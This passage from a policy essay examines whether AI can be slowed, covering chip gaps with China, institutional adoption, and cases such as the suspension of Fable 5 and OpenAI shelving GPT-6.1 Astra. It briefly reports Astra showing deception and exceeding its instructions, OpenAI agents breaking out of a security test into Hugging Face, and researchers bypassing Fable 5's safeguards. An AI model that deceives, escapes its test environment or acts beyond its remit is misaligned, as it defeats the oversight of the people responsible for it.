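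China has far fewer chips than the United States. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Huawei complex, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips by early 2028. For the two countries as a whole, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* at about seven to one.

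This gap wouldn't prevent China from training a dangerous model. Its 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete the 10²⁶ training run in about 36 days. Chinese models trail the leading models by only months, despite China's much smaller chip supply. A country's computing power therefore seems to limit how much AI it can run more than how capable its best model is.

Parrack uses this to argue that the United States can slow its research and keep deploying AI without falling behind China. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be safer and asks only whether the United States could do it and stay ahead. His calculation is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown means defeat, at least for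 the country with more chips.

The American advantage depends partly on policy. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and say export controls limit its growth. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In May the United States cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese firms.

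Theft could also erase an American lead. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He reasoned that if China stole the most capable system, American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On this view, rivalry is a reason to pause, at least until security improves.

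China might still refuse a treaty. An agreement that froze both countries at their present level would preserve America's advantage in chips, so China would probably want something in return.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They use "technological determinism" more narrowly than usual, to mean the belief that superintelligence will overcome every such obstacle. They find this belief among AI executives and among critics who concentrate on slowing the technology itself, and Barnett may hold it too.

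Their main example is medicine. If finding a drug takes four years, and testing and approving it takes another eight, AI that found drugs instantly would still leave an eight-year wait. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to work out how to make testing faster and still safe. They published this argument to announce a new research organization devoted to such obstacles, so they too have an interest in readers finding it important.

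The surveillance record supports the claim that adoption can be slow. Chicago and Detroit paid for live facial recognition and never switched it on, although no law stopped them. But slow adoption isn't the same as restraint, because a hospital that hasn't got around to using AI may start next year without needing a reason to reverse an earlier decision.

A determinist can reply that competition will remove slow adopters. A company that takes ten years to adopt a useful system may lose its customers to one that takes two. This is Dafoe's competitive selection, and it probably describes software firms and call centers well, because their customers can easily leave. It is less convincing for courts, police forces and public schools, because few people can switch to a faster one. It is also less convincing for countries. A country with slow drug trials can still buy a medicine that another country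 has tested, so its patients wait longer, but the delay doesn't ruin the country.

Institutions have the least influence over AI that a company uses internally. A developer that uses its own model for research needs no clinical trial, license or customer. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could speed up this research, and they plan to measure it. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. If that gap closed, a company could speed up its own research without waiting for the rest of society.

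### What carries over to development?

The surveillance cases are weak evidence that governments could prevent the development of more capable AI. Cities banned facial recognition while companies elsewhere kept improving it, and no city tried to stop them. Abandoned weapons programs are a closer comparison. They show that states can leave a powerful technology unfinished, though states usually did so when they had other weapons to rely on.

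Because AI depends on chips and large data centers, a limit on training is more practical than a limit on face-matching software would have been. At least the United States and China would have to take part, and the limit would have to come before anyone trained the model it was meant to prevent. Barnett thinks it would probably also have to cover research to last more than a few months, since more efficient methods would let developers reach the same ability without exceeding the limit. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites under them despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a file.

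On this evidence, a delay of several years is possible but would take unusual cooperation, and a permanent halt looks much less likely. Ege Erdil, who helped write Mechanize's essay, still expects full automation, with a median date of 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 discussion in which Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan that makes sense. A plan would be pointless if nobody's choices could affect what happened.

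### What carries over to deployment?

The surveillance evidence applies most directly where a public body uses AI to make decisions about people. A city that keeps AI out of welfare decisions is in much the same position as a city without facial recognition. It may pay more for staff, but no other city will take over its territory as a result, and residents can vote out officials who break the rule.

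Officials could get around a ban on AI more easily than they got around bans on facial recognition. Austin's detectives had to ask another department to run a search, and a reporter found the emails. An official whose department forbids AI can open a chatbot on a personal phone or run an open-weight model at home. Governments can respond by controlling the legal effect of a decision instead of access to the tool. If the law requires a judge to give reasons for a sentence and lets a higher court overturn a sentence that a model decided, the judge gains little by using the model secretly.

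Private companies under heavy competition are more like the large majority of Flock's customers, who kept their cameras. Lawsuits and licensing rules could narrow how these companies use AI, but most will probably adopt it where it saves them money. Armies have even stronger reasons to adopt it, and they can hide what they use. AI developers can deploy a model internally before anyone outside knows it exists, so a restriction on sales would not affect that use.

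## What has delayed, narrowed or stopped AI systems so far?

Governments and companies have delayed particular AI models, usually by weeks, and kept AI out of certain uses and places. None has yet stopped a general AI capability, and the models have kept improving. OpenAI canceled a model in September 2026 and released another seven weeks later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the new model beat the company's previous flagship by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

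The table classes the main cases by the same outcomes as the surveillance cases. A suspension that ended counts as a delay.

| Case | Outcome | What was off limits | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Delayed and redesigned | One product in one country | 4 weeks |
| Cruise's driverless taxis, 2023 | Stopped, but a rival kept growing | One company's cars | Permanently |
| Tucson data center, 2025 | Displaced and redesigned | One city's land and water | The project continued outside the city |
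| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Delayed, then narrowed | General access, then hacking and some biology | 2 months for general access |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Delayed and redesigned | One model, for everyone | 19 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Stopped, with a successor | One model | 7 weeks until the successor |
| AI in New York and Los Angeles schools, September 2026 | Narrowed | Use by students | About 3 months so far |
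| Waymo on California freeways, November 2026 | Narrowed | One kind of road | Under 1 month so far |

### Two months for Mythos, seven weeks for Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. The company gave it only to organizations that maintain important software, such as Apple and CrowdStrike, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The program, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, started with nearly 50 partners and added about 150 more in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

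Anthropic meant this to be temporary. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes Anthropic's "eventual goal" of letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of vetted users received Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

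The public therefore waited about two months for most of Mythos's capabilities and, half a year later, still cannot freely use it for hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of disinformation. OpenAI published the full model nine months later. Anthropic had a better reason to wait, because its partners could use the time to fix specific flaws, while no similar fix could protect the public from false news stories.

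OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looked more like a refusal. The company had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. The model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

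OpenAI showed restraint by giving up GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product that it could have sold. But it did release smaller models in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, which was 75 days after OpenAI's previous large model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 extra days for a better flagship. The later model may also be better behaved, though Keverenge reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and unfinished tasks.

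### Promises to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required stricter safeguards if a model became dangerous in certain ways, and a pause if the company could not put them in place in time. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

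In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give reasons to think the change is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and a footnote in the old policy had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause. Even so, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

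Under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. It argues that a careful company that stops alone falls behind careless ones. Mechanize's founders take this prisoner's dilemma for granted. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real but point out that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. The company did call for a synchronized worldwide mechanism to slow AI development in June, while releasing Fable 5 and preparing to sell shares, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

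OpenAI had made a similar promise, and it did pause, six months after Anthropic dropped its own. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company soon afterward found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. At that level the rules require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

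OpenAI's pause counts against the idea that no company can risk stopping alone. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 16 days after the announcement, so the pause evidently did little to delay a model that was nearly ready. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a report that Sam Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI had also just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, but that was because it was short of computing power.

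### The US government switches off a model

In the spring of 2026 the US government seemed unlikely to restrict AI models at all. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how President Trump postponed an order on advanced AI that he was due to sign on May 21, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders. The weaker order he signed on June 2 invited companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before its release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order explicitly ruled out its use to create a mandatory license.

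Ten days later the government used export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of such powers in this way. The order forbade access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order.

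The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order did not prevent anyone from getting a dangerous capability.

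Anthropic says the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, also gives the June 30 date. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also refuses harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about stricter refusals in biology and coding.

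Bove (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the standoff ended with the market for advanced models back where it had been before. This is true of what customers could buy, but Anthropic also promised to let the government test its most capable models before release, which made a voluntary arrangement harder to refuse. According to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the administration was by then asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer. By early September, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.

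These 19 days are the best evidence against the claim that AI can't be withdrawn once it has been released. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the government got it switched off in an evening. This was possible because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. The same order would have had little effect on an open-weight model. People also still had capable AI, because Anthropic's older models and all its rivals' models stayed available.

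The government has also punished a company for restricting the use of its AI. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI soon announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks, which it said contained similar limits. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal led to a change of supplier but preserved some of the restriction. Otherwise, it only moved the work to another supplier, as happened when Denver left Flock for Axon.

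### Italy's four weeks and Europe's rules

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On March 31, 2023, its data-protection regulator announced an order against OpenAI, saying the company had no legal basis for training on people's data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users that day. It restored the service on April 28, after adding clearer privacy notices, a form for people who did not want their data used in training, and a question about age.

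David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made much more use of tools that hide a user's location. The quick recovery suggests that many people got around the ban, though some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

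Privacy law has also delayed AI products before release. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's regulator said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. The version released there had more privacy protection than the first.

The EU's AI Act, which also restricts live facial recognition, sets permanent conditions for offering general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2025, companies that offer a new one in the EU have had to document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

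On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But a company doesn't need permission to release a model, so the Act delays a release only by the time needed for testing and paperwork.

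European lawmakers have been less firm about AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act's rules for such high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did not propose postponing the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties apply to a handful of large companies, most of which had already published similar safety policies. Thousands of smaller firms and public bodies would have to follow the high-risk rules, so many more organizations had a reason to ask for a delay.

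### Schools, freeways and data centers

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the block that May, when the chancellor called it a knee-jerk reaction. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reported that the city had since announced a ban on generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. These are the two largest school districts in the United States.

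The new bans have a better chance of lasting than the 2023 block, which officials imposed within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The districts have now seen several years of use, so their objections are based on experience, much as San Diego's objections to its cameras were. A school also risks little by waiting, because it won't lose pupils to other schools by having them write their own essays. But a school can't control what a 12-year-old does on a phone at home, so the bans limit AI use at school more than they limit children's overall use.

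Self-driving cars are easier to restrict because they need a permit and everyone can see them. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Meanwhile Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, kept expanding in San Francisco, so the state's action removed one company but did not end robotaxi service in the city.

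California restricted Waymo too, barring its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several of the cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That record is a good argument for keeping the cars on city streets, but it doesn't show that they can handle a closed freeway, so it made sense to restrict only freeway driving.

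Towns that refuse data centers come closer to restricting AI development, because companies need data centers to train models. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents blocked between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that they delayed. Residents have mostly objected to noise, water use and electricity bills, and rarely to what the computers would do.

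The best-known refusal changed a project but did not stop it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used the city's water for cooling. The developer kept the site, which lies in the surrounding county, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract that December. Refusals like this can raise costs and slow construction, but the world's AI computing power has kept growing quickly.

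### Holding back one dangerous skill

Codebreaking is a harder test of whether companies can give up one use of a general model. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two results its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. Neither result endangered a system in use.

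In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies responded on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said that their findings posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to them, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

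The agency has a strong case for its request. If a model finds a practical way to break a common cipher, anyone who has the method can read years of recorded messages before engineers replace the cipher. But the NSA also reads foreign communications, so it benefits if weaknesses stay secret. The Clipper chip is also a reason to be wary when the agency offers to manage other people's encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies.

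The companies can limit who uses their models to attack ciphers, but they probably can't remove the skill. Mythos Preview was good at attacking ciphers because it was good at mathematics and programming, and nobody has proposed to stop improving models at those. A pause would have stopped Anthropic's researchers from asking the model to attack ciphers, but the next general model would still be better at it. Freely downloadable models are only months behind, so the safeguards may mainly give engineers time to replace weak ciphers.

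### Limits that nobody has to obey yet

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it exceeded each limit, and the limits would rise as safety research and human abilities improved. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but that it had not set the threshold or said how a company would pass.

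A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability *p*₁, the word after that *p*₂, and so on for *N* words, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

Suppose the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/3), or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and scores have usually fallen as models became more capable.

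Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its guesses at the next word of a newspaper article. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. The objection seems decisive against using perplexity as the only measure, though OpenAI had not proposed using it alone.

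The exchange is still more than either company had offered before. Both had said that a company can fall behind if it holds back alone, and these two direct rivals have now published comparable figures and discussed what a common limit might be. No other company has to join them, and a company that broke the agreement would face no penalty.

Governments could impose the penalties. On the day Altman and Brockman made their proposal, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should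 come before a British law on AI. The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China belong to it, but its declarations do not bind its members.

US Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Trump said in early November that he did not mind "guardrails", but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Overriding a veto would take two thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so Democrats would need many Republicans. Republican senator Josh Hawley has supported AI licensing, but a permanent ban on superintelligence like the one Sanders proposed would be much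 harder to pass than a duty to report dangerous incidents.

New federal limits on AI could also weaken existing state ones. California already requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A draft federal bill that members of both parties released in June 2026 would set national rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.
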